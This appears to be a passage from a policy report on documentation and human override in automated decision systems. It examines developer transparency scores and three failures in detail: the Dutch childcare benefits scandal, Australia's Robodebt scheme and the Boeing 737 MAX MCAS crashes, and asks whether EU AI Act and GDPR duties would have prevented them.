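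A company that sells a general-purpose model can't foresee whether a customer will use it to summarise loan files or write birthday cards. It can't test every use, but it can state what it tested. A statement such as "We tested payslip reading on typed documents only" is useful to a bank even if the company never expected a bank to buy the model.

One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy. Participants had four weeks to report on 100 indicators and could request up to two more weeks. That is substantial work, but not extraordinary for a company selling an important product.

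Writing documentation is probably cheaper than testing the system separately on groups such as self-employed borrowers, and the developer must repeat those tests after each major update. The studies of published documents did not measure these costs, so they can't show whether the benefits would justify them.

The index shows no simple link between a developer's size and its openness, although fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. The AI start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, compared with 41 for Google and 35 for OpenAI. Two other relatively young companies, Mistral and Midjourney, scored only 18 and 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Their scores undermine the argument of one company that declined to take part because it said such transparency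 was not appropriate for firms serving businesses.

All of these companies are large enough to build foundation models, so their scores are weak evidence about a ten-person firm that makes loan software. Local Law 144 reduces the burden on employers by letting them rely on audits that pool data from several users of the same tool. But an employer can then publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and may not learn how the tool treats its own applicants.

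For a small developer, disclosing what it doesn't know is cheaper than paying for a larger study. If its test data included only 30 self-employed borrowers, it could say so in the instructions. The loan officer would still have no reliable error rate for that group, but would have a good reason to read a self-employed applicant's accounts before trusting the score.

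## Official inquiries: failures of explanation and override

An official inquiry can demand internal files and question people under oath, while outside auditors see only what developers and deployers publish. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Such evidence can show why nobody used an override, or why using it didn't help. But governments hold inquiries after disasters, not when a clerk notices and corrects a wrong figure, so inquiries can't tell us how often oversight works.

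### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, and the tax administration reclaims the money if it later decides they weren't entitled to it. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated it.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how the checks became harsher. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim other benefits. The tax administration responded by checking more applications before paying. A model trained on correct and incorrect applications used several dozen indicators to pick out suspect ones, which officials then checked by hand. One indicator was Dutch citizenship, and the AP found in 2020 that using it was discriminatory.

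The official who opened a selected application could have intervened. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that the system did not show officials why an application had a high risk score. An official who knew that nationality had raised the score might have discounted it. Without that explanation, the high score gave officials a reason to look for something wrong, and the benefit had so many conditions that small errors were easy to find.

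A small error could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Suppose parents received €12,000 and failed to pay €600 of their own share of the childcare costs. In 2014, tax officials proposed that parents in this position repay only the missing contribution, but under the "all or nothing" rule in force, they owed the full €12,000, or €500 a month for two years. Parents could ask for a payment plan suited to their income, but the administration rejected about two-thirds of these requests on the grounds of malice or gross negligence, often without a second official reviewing the case.

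Many families got into trouble without the risk model being involved. A special team investigated childcare organisations that it suspected of fraud, and the administration stopped payments to all parents who used an organisation before examining any of them individually. Senior officials assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no figures to support this.

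Parents could object, but the tax administration did not explain its decisions clearly, so parents who didn't know which document was missing couldn't send it. The administration also took far too long over objections and did not handle them independently of the first assessor.

People higher up also had chances to intervene. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that officials could judge each case on its merits and called the strict approach merely "arguable", but the administration chose it anyway. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the strict approach until October 2019, so officials could say that the law left them no choice. They also had a financial reason not to look for an alternative, because the administration had to recoup €25 million of extra funding every year by cutting incorrect payments. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser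 who is now the state secretary in charge of compensation, wrote that the administration had made errors and should compensate parents in one group of cases, but nobody passed this on to the responsible minister.

An algorithm was only partly responsible for the affair, although it often gets all the blame. People chose and defended the policies of stopping payments to whole groups and demanding full repayment. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, so its report can't show how many families the model harmed.

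**Compensation.** By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had fully assessed the cases of nearly 70,000 parents and recognised 43,753 victims, including 3,337 who accepted €30,000 and declined a full assessment, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). It had spent about €6.9 billion on the whole operation and budgeted €11.3 billion. A quick first check had missed 14,805 parents who were later recognised after a full assessment.

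The number of victims is disputed. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Palmen rejected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that postal records can show that the tax administration sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied, and she refused to reassess everyone. Poor records have made the dispute very hard to settle. The tax administration could have answered the question from its files if it had logged each letter, each reply and the reason for stopping each benefit.

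The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027 but could miss that date. One foundation handling claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month in September and needs to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The cost of compensation may also rise, because on 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to written parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

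### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Australian welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those reports with annual tax records, and when they didn't match it could spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes.

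Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing for the 13 fortnights in which she received benefits. Averaged over the year, her income is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the calculation takes away $425 for each of those 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $5,525, even though she owes nothing.

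Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payroll records before raising a debt. The scheme largely removed that step and left recipients to prove the calculation wrong. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who got a letter in late 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

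This system would have been easy to explain, unlike a model with hundreds of inputs. The sentence "We divided your annual income by 26" is short and accurate, and it would have been enough for many people to spot the mistake, though it would not have helped those who could no longer find their payslips.

Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly overrode the system by rejecting income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the department did not appeal them, so no higher ruling forced the department to change the method for everyone else.

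A bank could make the same mistake. If officers correct the same error in 50 loan files but nobody with the authority to change the software reads their reasons, the software will keep refusing applicants because of that error when no officer checks their files.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, and some victims killed themselves. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement that gives about 125,000 claimants A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

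### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes also involved conventional automation. They are relevant to override because Boeing left an automatic function out of the pilots' manual, and investigators could reconstruct almost second by second what the pilots did when it activated.

The function, called MCAS, was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. MCAS relied on one sensor, so a single fault could trigger it repeatedly.

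In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the manual. A US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes concluded in 2020 that Boeing had wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing's defence was that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because they already had a checklist for a stabiliser that moved by itself, whatever the cause:

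1. Hold the control column firmly and disengage the autopilot and autothrottle.
2. If the stabiliser keeps moving, set two cutout switches beside the throttles to "cutout". This disconnects the electric motor, and MCAS with it.
3. Adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin responding within four seconds. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

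On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance report mentioned neither the switches nor the most serious warning. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and faced several alarms at once. Because MCAS kept stopping and starting, the fault did not look like the continuous movement pilots train for. The captain countered it more than 20 times without using the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

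The FAA then ordered airlines to give pilots the cutout steps. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew followed those steps, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. American and French investigators thought the crew's handling, including their failure to reduce engine power, had also contributed.

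Pilots who used the switches the day before the first crash survived, which is good evidence for documenting an override. But the second crash is a warning against relying on documentation, because an override can stop working if people use it too late. Before the MAX flew passengers again, Boeing rewrote the manual and also redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event.

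### A warning to the Dutch tax administration

The strongest recent finding by a regulator about automated decisions without human intervention led to the fine on Uber, which Uber has appealed. A less conclusive 2025 case involves the tax administration that ran the childcare benefits system.

In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR and other rules, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). These tools help choose which tax returns officials will check. According to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the AP's letter expressed serious doubts about whether the tools complied, but a news site reported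 that the AP considered more than 50 of them illegal, which the tax administration considered exaggerated.

This case suggests that even after a public inquiry and billions of euros in compensation, the administration still did not convincingly document why it selects the people it does. It doesn't show that the tools harmed anyone.

### Past failures under today's duties

In the two benefits cases, one public body was responsible for both the system and its use, so the division between developer and deployer is partly artificial.

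| Case | Developer | Deployer | Law and regulators | Would today's documentation duties have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Used citizenship as an indicator and gave officials scores without reasons | Stopped payments to whole groups and gave parents unclear decisions | No hardship clause; courts accepted full repayment until 2019 | Perhaps the discriminatory scoring, but not the group stops or full repayments |
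| Robodebt | Built averaging into the debt calculation | Removed staff checks and carried on after losing appeals | Individual rulings did not stop the scheme | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Relied on one sensor and left MCAS out of the manual | Lion Air's crew and engineers did not identify the fault before the next flight | The FAA approved the omission | Possibly the first crash, if similar duties had applied; probably not the second |

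The AI Act would probably treat the Dutch risk model as high-risk, because it helped decide whose benefit claims officials would investigate. Its technical documentation would have to include tests for discriminatory effects, and an honest test should have exposed the problem with citizenship. But the tax administration would have been testing its own model and writing instructions for its own staff. If the model were already in use today, it would not have to comply until August 2030.

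Even full compliance would have left the harshest rule in place. An official could have ignored the risk score, read the file carefully, found a missing signature and still reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Dutch administrative law already required officials to give parents proper reasons, so their failure to do so was not mainly due to a lack of duties.

A European version of Robodebt might fall outside the AI Act, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR would help more, because Article 22 applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. A recipient could demand an explanation and a human review. That might well have rescued the student in the example, but the department could have continued to use averaging on everyone who didn't complain. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful,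 so the officials responsible could have discovered the problem without better documentation. Stopping it required them to act on the warning, or someone outside the department to have the power to stop them.

The AI Act would not have helped the pilots directly either, since MCAS followed fixed rules and the Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. If duties like those in Articles 13 and 14 had applied, Boeing would have had to describe the function and how to stop it, and pilots on the first flight that crashed might have recognised what was happening. But Article 14 sets no time limit for an override, so Boeing could have documented the cutout switches and kept its four-second assumption. A useful duty would require developers to test how long ordinary users take to respond while several alarms are sounding, and to redesign the system if they take too long.
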